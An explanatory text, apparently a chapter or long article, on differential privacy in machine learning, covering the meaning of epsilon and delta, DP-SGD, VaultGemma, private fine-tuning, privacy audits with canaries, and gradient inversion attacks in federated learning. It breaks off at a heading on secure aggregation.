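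An old survey method shows how randomness can protect privacy. A researcher asks people whether they have used an illegal drug. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user says "yes" with probability 3/4 and a non-user with probability 1/4, so a "yes" doesn't prove that someone has used the drug. The researcher can still estimate the share of people who have. If that share is q, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + q/2, so 40% "yes" answers suggest that q is about 30%.

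For training, the full definition is

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- M is the training algorithm, including its random choices. M(D) is the model it produces from dataset D.
- D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one record.
- S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would complete the first line of a certain patient's letter with her diagnosis.
- P is the probability over the random choices in M.
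- e is the constant 2.718…, and ε (epsilon) is a number of at least 0 that limits the ratio between the two probabilities.
- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, between 0 and 1.

The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets, in both directions, and for every S. In the survey, the largest ratio between the probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0. Training algorithms such as DP-SGD meet the definition by limiting each example's influence and adding random noise.

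The guarantee holds even if the recipient knows every other record, has unlimited computing power and queries the model for years. But it is a property of the training algorithm, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting the finished weights. A recipient has to trust the hospital's account of the training or ask for evidence of how it was done.

"Differ in one record" can mean adding or removing a record, or replacing one with another. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, explain that the replacement version is about twice as strong for the same ε, so comparing two guarantees requires knowing which version each one uses.

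### What ε means

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a patient's letter was in the training data. With δ = 0, Bayes' rule gives

odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

An observer who starts out undecided has odds of 1 to 1. At ε = 1, those odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a confidence of 73%. The table also shows an observer who starts with a 1% suspicion.

| ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 1% |
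| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper limits for a perfect attack in the worst case, and real attacks usually reveal less. At ε = 8 the limit hardly restricts membership inference, but it can still protect a secret that is hard to guess. Suppose a model trained without a patient's letter has one chance in a billion of completing it with her nine-digit patient number. Training on the letter at ε = 8 could raise that chance to at most about three in a million.

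Experts disagree about how large ε can safely be. Near and Darais report a consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases, and warn that some deployments have used values as high as 20. Ponomareva and colleagues describe values below 10 as reasonable. At ε = 10, an observer who starts out undecided could in theory become 99.995% confident that particular data was used in training, so the case for such a value has to rely mostly on evidence that known attacks perform poorly.

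### What δ means

The allowance δ has to be very small. For example, an algorithm could pick one of a million patient records at random and publish it in full. Replacing one patient's record changes the probability of any result by at most one in a million. The algorithm therefore meets the replacement version of the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001, even though it exposes a patient every time it runs.

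For this reason, δ should be well below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues give 1/n^1.1 as an example, which is about 0.00000025 for a million records. The pair (ε, δ) alone does not rule out publishing a whole record, although most DP training methods do not fail in this way.

The same algorithm satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs, because a larger δ allows a smaller ε, so an organisation can make its ε look better by choosing a larger δ. A single pair can also understate the protection. The US Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for its 2020 redistricting data. This pair alone does not rule out an attacker who detects almost every member while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members.

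*Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) examines the more detailed guarantee behind that pair. At the same 1% error rate, that guarantee gives as much protection as ε = 4.25 with δ = 0, which would limit the attacker to detecting about 70% of members. This is still weak protection in the worst case, but much better than the published pair suggests.

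### What counts as one record

A guarantee with ε = 2 means little until the developer says what a record is. This is the *unit of privacy*.

| Unit | Neighbouring datasets differ in | What the unit may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence | One stretch of tokens | A letter can span several sequences |
| Document | One letter | A patient can have many letters |
| Person | Everything in one patient's file | Other patients' files may mention the same facts |
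| Organisation | Everything from one hospital | Few datasets include enough organisations |

Smaller units are easier to protect. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a language model of that name, gives a guarantee for each sequence of 1,024 tokens and counts repeated sequences separately. Ponomareva and colleagues note that DP fine-tuning of a language model typically needs tens of thousands of units, which is feasible when each unit is a patient but hardly feasible when each is a hospital.

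Repeated secrets are common. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) examined 13 secrets in emails from the energy company Enron. Even with duplicate emails removed, each secret appeared in 0.07% to 3% of the training examples. At those rates, a secret would appear in 70 to 3,000 of the hospital's 100,000 letters.

### One secret in 200 letters

Suppose that a patient's HIV diagnosis appears in 200 letters, and that the hospital trained with ε = 2 and δ = 0 for each letter. *Group privacy* describes what this guarantee means for all 200 together. Removing the letters one at a time gives a chain of datasets, each differing from the last in one record. Each removal can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε, so after k removals

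P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · P[M(D without the k records) ∈ S]

The guarantee for the group is therefore kε, here 200 × 2 = 400. Since e^400 has 174 digits and no probability can exceed 1, this limit allows almost any leak. The model may still not reveal the diagnosis, but the guarantee no longer gives a useful reason to think it won't.

When δ is above zero, the extra allowance grows too. For k records it can reach

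δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

With ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this passes 1 at the thirteenth record, and from then on the calculation guarantees nothing.

The hospital could instead treat each patient as the unit, so that neighbouring datasets differ in one patient's whole file. If all 200 letters are in her file, her guarantee is ε = 2. But if 20 of them are in the files of four relatives, the secret affects five units, and the limit rises to 5 × 2 = 10.

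| Unit with ε = 2 and δ = 0 | Units that contain the secret | Guarantee for the secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter | 200 | 400 |
| Patient, all letters in her own file | 1 | 2 |
| Patient, some letters in four relatives' files | 5 | 10 |

Person-level protection also requires the hospital to know who each letter is about. This is difficult for emails because one message can have several recipients and quote other people. Ponomareva and colleagues note that practically no dataset has perfect labels for every person involved. One partial solution is to assign each message to everyone who sent or received it, then limit how many messages per person enter the training set.

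### Using the same data again

*Composition* describes how privacy loss adds up for one record over many releases, unlike group privacy, which concerns many records in one release. If several DP algorithms use the same data, their ε and δ values add up. Ten analyses with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1. If the hospital trains a new model on the same letters every month with ε = 2, the total after a year is 24. Organisations therefore often set a *privacy budget*, a limit on the total ε for a dataset.

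Simple addition often overstates the loss. When the algorithms add Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, analysts can use another measure of privacy loss, μ, which combines as

μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_k²)

Twelve equal releases then raise μ by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, instead of 12. The difference is greater within a training run, where each step that uses the data counts as a release. Over 10,000 equal steps, μ grows by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. Without this kind of accounting, a long run would need far more noise for the same guarantee.

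### What differential privacy does not promise

DP does not hide facts about groups. Near and Darais illustrate this with a made-up finding that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. Leaving one Joe out of the data would barely change this finding, so a DP analysis can reveal it. Anyone can then guess that a particular Joe likes the drink, even if he was never in the data.

The same kind of inference can do harm. Suppose the hospital's model shows that a certain drug often damages the kidneys of people over 70. An insurer that knows a man of 75 takes the drug could raise his premium. DP does not prevent this, because the insurer could have drawn the same conclusion even if the man had never been a patient there. A rule against all such inferences would also stop the hospital from learning that the drug is dangerous.

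Finally, DP limits only what the algorithm's output reveals, so it does not stop the operator of the training machines from reading the raw letters. Protecting the letters from the operator requires a trusted execution environment or federated learning with secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals the sum of many updates but no single update.

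## Training with differential privacy, and its cost

Ordinary training gives no differential privacy (DP) guarantee, because nothing limits how far one unusual training example can move the model's parameters. The usual solution is *differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It caps how much each example can contribute to a gradient step and adds random noise to the sum of the contributions.

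### The algorithm

Suppose the hospital trains on n letters. In the standard version, which Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, set out, each step works as follows:

1. Pick a batch by including each letter independently with probability q. The batch size varies around B = qn.
2. Compute a separate gradient g_i for each letter in the batch.
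3. Clip each gradient. If its norm (its length, written ‖g_i‖) is more than C, shrink it to C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. There is one coordinate per parameter, and σ is the *noise multiplier*.
6. Divide by B and use the result to update the model.
7. Update the record of how much privacy the run has spent.

In one line, with z standing for a list of standard Gaussian random numbers:

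w_new = w_old − (η/B) · (Σ g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + σC · z)

Take a batch of three letters whose gradients have norms 0.5, 2 and 10, and let C = 1.

| Norm before clipping | Multiplied by | Norm after clipping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

If all three gradients pointed the same way, the third letter would supply 80% of the sum before clipping and 40% after. With clipping, adding or removing any letter changes the sum by at most 1. With σ = 1, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, equal to the most any letter can contribute.

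### Why DP-SGD needs large batches

The noise in the sum does not depend on the number of letters, so dividing by a larger batch size leaves less noise in the average.

| Batch size | Noise per coordinate in the average (σ = 1, C = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.033 |
| 300 | 0.0033 |
| 3,000 | 0.00033 |

In a model with a billion parameters, noise of 0.00033 per parameter has a total length of 0.00033 × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 10, while the average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. The model can still learn because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly cancels out over many steps, while the gradients keep pointing in similar directions.

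Large batches take more compute per update because the model has to process every example in the batch. A batch of 3,000 takes about 1,000 times as much arithmetic as a batch of three. Clipping can also take more memory, because DP-SGD needs each example's gradient separately before adding them together, while ordinary software can add gradients as it computes them. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient of a billion-parameter model takes 2 gigabytes. Storing 3,000 of them would take 6 terabytes, so practical software handles a few examples at a time.

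A larger batch also means that each letter takes part in more steps, so privacy loss adds up faster. The hospital then has to raise σ to keep the same ε. Up to a point, σ rises more slowly than the batch size, so the average still becomes less noisy.

### Keeping track of the privacy spent

A *privacy accountant* is a program that calculates ε for a whole run. Removing one letter shifts the sum by at most C. In the worst case, an attacker at each step tries to distinguish noise centred on 0 from noise that is centred on C if the letter is in the batch, which has probability q, and on 0 otherwise. A small q makes this harder because the letter is usually absent. The accountant combines all the steps to calculate ε for a chosen δ. The result depends on q, σ, δ and the number of steps, but not on C, because the noise grows in proportion to C.

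According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), the standard analysis behind this calculation assumes an attacker who knows q, σ and both candidate datasets, and who sees the update that came from one of them. Because the guarantee holds against an attacker who sees every update, the hospital can publish its checkpoints without further privacy loss. It can also run the calculation in reverse, choosing ε and the number of steps and then finding the smallest σ that meets them.

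### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025, still appears to be the largest language model trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Others have applied DP to larger models, but only for fine-tuning.

*VaultGemma* describes a language model trained with differential privacy on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles, the same data that Google used for its 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

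Each step used about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens, roughly 66 times the batch size of the larger Olmo 3 model. Over 100,000 steps, this comes to about 53 trillion tokens, equivalent to four passes through the data. With σ = 0.614, the noise in the average gradient had a total length of only about 0.04 × C. The run used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips.

The guarantee is weaker for repeated text. Google's sampling could include one document up to seven times, though most sources appeared fewer than three times. For a document that appeared seven times, with each copy in its own sequence, group privacy gives ε = 14 and δ of about 0.00002. Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, says that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence. This is slightly overstated, since ε = 2 still allows that sequence to make an answer up to 7.4 times as likely.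 The model can generally supply a fact that occurs in many sequences, whether or not the fact is private.

### Scaling laws for private training

Google chose the model's size and batch size with a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to smaller runs that predicts how well a larger one will do. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They found that they could predict the loss from the model's size, the number of steps and the *noise-batch ratio*, which is the noise per coordinate in the average gradient. The compute for a run is roughly

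compute = 6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps

When compute is fixed, a larger batch leaves less of it for the model, so the best model size is much smaller with differential privacy (DP). For 10²² arithmetic operations, McKenna and colleagues estimate the best size at about 100 million parameters with DP and 10 billion without it. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, but they recommend 1,000 to 100,000 for DP training with ε between 1 and 10. VaultGemma used about 53,000.

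With one sequence from each of 100 million people and ε = 1, the best results need about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Compute beyond that brings almost no improvement unless the developer also gets data from more people or accepts a larger ε. To train a billion-parameter model well, McKenna and colleagues suggest data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. No hospital has that many patients, so a hospital cannot train a capable language model from scratch with differential privacy on its own records.

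Loosening the privacy guarantee removes these costs only slowly. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best balance of model size and data was closer to the best balance at ε = 1 than to that for ordinary training.

McKenna and colleagues trained every model with a batch size of 1,024 and calculated the effect of larger batches. Their models also filled in missing words instead of predicting the next one. VaultGemma's final loss was still within 1% of the prediction from a refined version of their method.

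### How good VaultGemma is

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a newer Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019. Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, lists the tests. Scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
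| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| ARC-e (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. The scores broadly support this, though VaultGemma is well behind GPT-2 on HellaSwag. A model that always answered "yes" would also get about 62% on BoolQ. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training method rather than from DP. The gap is largest on TriviaQA, which depends most on remembering particular facts.

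Google also ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages, and counted near-copies with up to 10% of the text changed as reproductions. VaultGemma reproduced none of the passages, whereas every Gemma model trained without DP reproduced some.

This is good evidence that such leaks are rare, but zero in a million is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about three in a million, which would be about 38,000 passages across some 12.7 billion training sequences. A weaker model might also memorise less even without DP, and Google did not compare VaultGemma with an equally weak non-DP model trained on the same data.

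### More false statements

General benchmarks can understate how much DP reduces factual accuracy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles. A program split each generated article into claims and checked them against the real one. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the real article supported.

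| Topic | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B used the same mixture of training data as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on the science articles, even though they date from after 2020 and GPT-2 could not have trained on them.

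DP similarly reduced the gains from fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 articles. On artificial intelligence topics, the original model scored 32.9%. Fine-tuning without DP raised this to 37.7%, while fine-tuning with DP gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. At the stricter setting, ε = 8, the model seems to have gained no factual accuracy on subjects new to it. Its knowledge from pretraining was largely unaffected.

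Perplexity, the usual measure of a private model's quality, doesn't always reflect how often the model makes false claims. On many science topics, the private version had lower perplexity, which normally indicates a better model, but made more false claims. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models spread their predictions over more possible next words, and they suggest that this makes wrong answers more likely.

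They also trained the original GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, to test how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it. Training made 15 passes over the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of the facts. These thresholds are rough because only five facts were tested at each frequency, and they depend on the amount of data and the batch size. VaultGemma did learn some facts at ε = 2.

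This could be a safety problem for the hospital, because a model trained with differential privacy might write a fluent letter with the wrong dose, and a doctor would have to catch the error.

### Rare groups

DP also tends to reduce accuracy most for groups with few examples. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported that DP-SGD widened a gender classifier's existing accuracy gap between white and black faces.

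Clipping and noise both make it harder for the model to learn from unfamiliar or rare examples. A model usually makes larger errors on unfamiliar examples, so their gradients are longer and clipping shrinks them more. The noise also matters more when few examples push the model in the same direction. If one letter in 1,000 concerns a certain disease, a batch of 3,000 will contain about three such letters. Together they can contribute at most 3C to the sum, while the noise is as large as it would be if every letter concerned the disease.

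Better software can't entirely remove this loss of accuracy, because differential privacy has to hide what any one patient contributed, and a pattern that appears in only two or three patients is almost as identifying as one patient's record. Collecting more records from the rare group would help.

### A lower limit on the noise

A developer might hope to escape these costs by using very little noise in each step. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved that this fails against the standard attacker. If one pass through the data takes M steps, meaningful privacy requires at least

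σ ≥ 1 / √(2 ln M)

For M = 390 steps per pass, the minimum noise level σ is 0.29. With less noise, an attacker who sees every update can tell whether a record was in the data with false-alarm and miss rates that are both 28% or lower, compared with 50% for guessing. More steps hardly help, since a run with 23 million steps per pass would still need σ of about 0.17.

Adding the minimum noise does not make training private. Ertan and van Dijk trained an image classifier for 25 passes with σ = 0.29 and batches of 128. The noise reduced its accuracy from 82.2% to 43.4%, and ε was still at least 219. With batches of 512 and slightly more noise, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 61.9%. They had chosen most of the settings for training without noise, so careful tuning would probably reduce the drop in accuracy.

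VaultGemma is consistent with the proof. The same formula gives a minimum of about 0.22 for it, and Google used 0.614, relying on very large batches to limit the damage. The proof concerns an attacker who sees every update. Someone who has only the finished model sees less, but researchers have no general proof of how much this improves privacy for deep networks.

### Private fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a pretrained language model with differential privacy loses much less accuracy than training one from scratch. The model only has to learn the new task from the private data, and with LoRA the noise affects only a small set of added parameters.

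In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model for code completion on internal code from the software company JetBrains. The original model scored 69.3 on a text-similarity measure, compared with 74.8 after fine-tuning with differential privacy and 75.3 after fine-tuning without it. A membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.901 against the model fine-tuned without differential privacy and 0.606 against the one fine-tuned with it.

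These results provide little evidence about the formal guarantee. With ε of about 30, that guarantee allows one example to change a probability by a factor of up to about 10 trillion. The case for this model's privacy therefore depends on how strong the attack was. The private model also trained on 80,000 examples, compared with 8 million for the ordinary one, so the difference in AUC may not come from DP alone.

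Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, used stricter values of ε, from 0.1 to 10, on six code models with 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters. At ε = 10, memorisation fell by nearly 100% for import statements and about 70% for software licences, but only about 20% for control-flow code such as loops. The models passed about as many programming tests with DP as without it. They may have kept this ability from pretraining, since their predictions on new code from the same projects worsened at the lower values of ε. Catal and colleagues set δ to 1/n, which is too large to rule out exposing a whole record.

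Catal and colleagues also measured energy use and training time, which both rose with DP, but not by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.27 to 0.39 across four measures). They concluded that DP adds no meaningful overhead, but six models are too few to support that conclusion. Chance could explain the rise, but a non-significant result doesn't rule out a real overhead. With six models, the test they used to compare pairs of settings cannot give a p-value below 2/2⁶ ≈ 0.031, even if all six change in the same direction.

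The results are evidence against a large increase in energy use that is consistent across models. But Catal and colleagues used batches of 32 with and without DP, so they measured only the extra work per example, not the effect of the much larger batches that private training often needs.

Private reinforcement learning also looks feasible. Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ε = 8 for each problem in the training set. The model kept 85% to 90% of the improvement from ordinary training on two sets of mathematics problems, but only 45% on a test of common sense, where it had more to learn.

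### The dispute over public pretraining

These results suggest that a practical approach is to take a model pretrained on public web data without DP and fine-tune it on private data with DP. A hospital with 100,000 letters could do this. The guarantee for the letters is as strong as if the hospital had trained the whole model with DP, provided the letters were not in the pretraining data.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object that data on the public web can itself be sensitive. People post things about others without permission, publish private details by mistake, or write for a small audience without expecting a company to train on the text. A model pretrained on that text may repeat it. Calling such a model "private" after fine-tuning could mislead people and damage trust in DP. *VaultGemma* likewise notes that private fine-tuning does not erase what a model has already memorised.

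They also object that researchers often test the recipe on data that resembles the web, which may make it look better than it would be on medical records. Their other objection is that the largest pretrained models are too big for many users to run themselves, so using them can mean sending private data to another company.

One reply is that the claim is sound if the developer states exactly which data it covers. If the original weights are already public, publishing the fine-tuned model reveals nothing about the web data that someone could not have learned from the original. Refusing to use the model would deprive patients of a benefit without protecting anyone whose text is in the web data. This argument is convincing for a hospital that uses an existing public model, but it does not justify training the original model on the sensitive text or apply if the original weights are secret.

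Another response is to reduce the risk during pretraining. Developers can honour opt-outs and remove personal information, as the Apertus team did, though neither measure catches everything. They can also pretrain with DP. Google suggests VaultGemma, which was pretrained this way, as a starting point for sensitive applications where the pretraining data must not add to the risk. But a hospital that chose it would get a much weaker model. And although DP limits what a model reveals about a text, it gives the author no say over whether a company uses the text.

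Later experiments partly support the objection about testing. The study by Grigorenko and colleagues is encouraging because the code was internal, although it probably resembles public code in the same language. The GPT-J results are less encouraging, because fine-tuning at ε = 8 produced no measurable gain in accuracy where the subject was new to the model. The recipe seems to work best when the private data requires skills the model mostly has already, so the hospital should test it on its own letters before relying on published results.

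### How implementations fail

The proof behind DP-SGD covers the algorithm as written, and real training code often differs from it.

Training code often forms batches differently from the way the privacy analysis assumes. The usual analysis assumes *Poisson sampling*, in which each letter has an independent chance of entering each batch. Most training software instead shuffles the letters and deals them into equal batches, which is faster. Shuffling includes every letter exactly once per pass, whereas Poisson sampling at the same average rate leaves a given letter out of a whole pass about 37% of the time, which adds to the attacker's uncertainty. Ertan and van Dijk report that most practical implementations shuffle but publish the ε for Poisson sampling, so the true protection can be weaker than the stated figure. Google switched to a form of Poisson sampling for VaultGemma, padding or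 trimming the batches to a fixed size. Padding made up less than 2% of each batch.

Developers also tend to leave tuning out of the total privacy loss. Suppose the hospital tries 20 learning rates with ε = 2 each and releases the best model. Its choice depends on all 20 runs, so adding their privacy losses gives ε = 40 instead of 2. In 2019, Liu and Talwar showed that a developer who makes a random number of runs and releases only the best can limit the total ε to about three times that of one run. Tuning on public data does not add to the privacy loss.

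Some researchers do count such choices against the privacy budget. *DP-SAPF* (2026) describes a method for image models that uses private data to choose which parameters to train, and this step uses only 0.17% of the budget. *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* (2026) reports setting aside 0.5 of a total ε of 2 for choosing the best synthetic records. By contrast, Grigorenko and colleagues searched over five LoRA sizes and four values of ε, and their figure of about 30 is for the final run.

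Bugs can remove the protection without a visible sign, because a model with too little noise performs better. If a programmer adds noise meant for the average gradient to the sum of the gradients, then divides by the batch size, a batch of 3,000 gets 1/3,000 of the intended noise. Some network components, such as batch normalisation, mix information between examples, so clipping each gradient no longer limits one example's influence. Predictable random numbers would let an attacker subtract the noise.

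Clipping the wrong unit is a subtler mistake. If reinforcement learning code clips the gradient of each answer separately, a problem with G answers can contribute up to G × C, although the analysis allows for only C. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by combining all the answers to a problem before clipping. They also wrote tests that one problem cannot affect another's gradient and that clipping and sampling work as the proof assumes.

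Established libraries help developers avoid such errors. Meta maintains Opacus, and *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents JAX Privacy, which Google used for VaultGemma. A developer using a correct library can still form batches incorrectly or leave hyperparameter tuning out of the total privacy loss.

### Auditing with planted examples

In a *privacy audit*, an auditor attacks the training code to see whether it leaks more than the claimed ε allows. The auditor invents records, called *canaries*, such as a discharge letter with a random patient number, and adds some of them to the training data. The auditor then tries to tell from the trained model which canaries were added.

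In the simplest version, the auditor trains many models with a canary and many without it, then runs a membership attack on each. Let a be the share of models trained with the canary that the attack flags, and b the share of the others that it flags. Rearranging the definition of DP gives

ε ≥ ln((a − δ) / b)

Suppose the attack flags 400 of 1,000 models trained with the canary and 10 of 1,000 trained without it. The ratio is 40, which suggests that ε is at least 3.7. After allowing for chance, the auditor can be 95% confident that ε is at least 3.0. If the developer had claimed ε = 2 with a tiny δ, the auditor could show that the claim was false without finding the bug.

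Training 2,000 models is impractical when the models are large. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed how to audit a single training run by planting many canaries at once. The auditor might invent 1,000 letters, toss a coin to decide whether to include each one, and later guess whether each of the 100 letters it is most sure about was included. If the claim that ε = 2 and δ = 0 is true, each guess has at most an 88% chance of being right. The chance of getting 95 or more right is then less than 2%, so that result would be strong evidence against the claim.

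Audits have found errors in implementations of private training. In 2022, Tramèr and colleagues audited a published implementation and showed, with far more than 99.99% confidence, that it did not provide the privacy its developers claimed.

An audit cannot prove that a claimed ε is true. If the auditor guesses only 55 of 100 letters correctly, the training may be very private, or the attack may be poor. A better attack or a different canary might reveal more, and the definition of differential privacy covers every possible record and attack. The number of trials also limits what an audit can detect. In the example with 2,000 models, even a perfect attack could show only that ε is at least about 5.6. Zhao and colleagues point out that attacks and audits give a lower limit on leakage, so they cannot replace the mathematical proof that gives the upper limit.

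## Training on data that is never pooled

DP-SGD assumes that whoever runs the training can read every record. Three hospitals that want to train a model together may not be allowed to give their letters to each other or to an outside company. In *federated learning*, each hospital keeps its letters, trains the model on its own computers, and shares only its changes to the model.

### Federated averaging with three hospitals

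Google researchers introduced federated learning in 2016, along with its standard algorithm, *federated averaging*. Suppose hospital A has 1,000 letters, B has 3,000 and C has 6,000. A central server coordinates many rounds of training:

1. The server sends the current model to all three hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own letters, usually for several gradient steps.
3. Each hospital sends back an *update*, which is the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received.
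4. The server averages the updates, weighting each hospital by its number of letters, and adds the average to the model.
5. The next round starts from the new model.

With Δ_k for hospital k's update, n_k for its number of letters and n for the total, the server computes

w_new = w_old + Σ (n_k / n) · Δ_k

Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50 and the three hospitals send updates of +0.02, −0.02 and +0.05. The weighted average is 0.1 × 0.02 − 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.026, so the parameter becomes 0.526.

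Taking several local steps per round reduces communication. At two bytes per parameter, one update to an 8-billion-parameter model is 16 gigabytes, unless the hospitals train only a small LoRA adapter. But if the hospitals treat very different patients, too many local steps make their copies of the model diverge, and the averaged model may not work well for any of them. Most research on attacks uses a simpler variant called FedSGD, in which each hospital sends the gradient of a single batch.

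### "The data never leaves, so it is private"

The raw letters stay in the hospitals, but each hospital computes its update from its letters, so the update carries information about them. Reconstructing training examples from such an update is called *gradient inversion*.

In the simplest case, the server can recover a record from gradients by division. A neuron in a network's first layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds a number called a bias, and stays inactive if the result is negative. If only one record x in the batch activates the neuron, the gradient for its weights is c · x and the gradient for its bias is c, where c is a number that depends on the rest of the network. Suppose the record contains an age of 62 and a blood pressure of 140, and c = 0.01. The server receives gradients of 0.62 and 1.40 for the weights and 0.01 for the bias. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias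 gradient gives 62 and 140.

When several records activate the same neuron, the division gives a useless mixture of them. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that can separate such mixtures. It first recovers each record that is the only one to activate some neuron, then calculates what those records contributed to the whole gradient and subtracts it. This leaves other neurons with only one unknown record, and the process repeats. The table shows how many ImageNet photographs the attack recovered exactly when the server followed the protocol and only studied what it received.

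| Images in the batch | Share recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 64 | 99.7% |
| 128 | 94.7% |
| 256 | 17.5% |
| 512 | 3.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.7% |

The conditions favoured the attacker. The network had only two layers and random starting weights, and the client sent the gradient of one batch.

Text is harder to recover because the attacker has to find exact words. The attack in *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) uses the gradient to shortlist likely words, builds candidate sentences from them, and picks the set of sentences whose gradients add up to the observed one. Li and Li tested it on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, with batches of 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens. The reconstructions scored 76 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the text matches in the same order, compared with 32 for the best earlier attack. At 76, much of a discharge letter would probably be readable, although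 a particular name or dose could be wrong. The attack also recovered substantial text when clients took several local steps before sending an update.

### When reconstruction fails

Large batches defeat many attacks, as the ImageNet results show, but the type of network also matters. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked modern vision models under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one image per update and a server that already knew its label. They recovered an image with recognisable structure from only one of five ImageNet classifiers, and their attacks failed completely against three object detectors in their normal training mode. Small design choices had a large effect. In one network, the order of two operations determined whether the attack produced a recognisable image or noise.

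Valadi and colleagues conclude that this kind of reconstruction is improbable for modern vision models if the server follows the protocol. They did not test text, and they excluded attackers who have a model of what the client's data looks like, so their result offers little assurance to hospitals training a language model on letters.

Adding a little noise to the updates is not a dependable defence either. *TIGER* (2026) describes an attack on language models that, by one measure, still recovered over 70% of the words after the client added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. Noise protects reliably only when the client also clips its update and uses a privacy calculation to set the amount of noise, as in DP-SGD.

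Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that each provider's model weights might contain sensitive information that the other could extract, though it did not show that anyone had done so. The project was not extended.

### Secure aggregation: 3, 5 and 7

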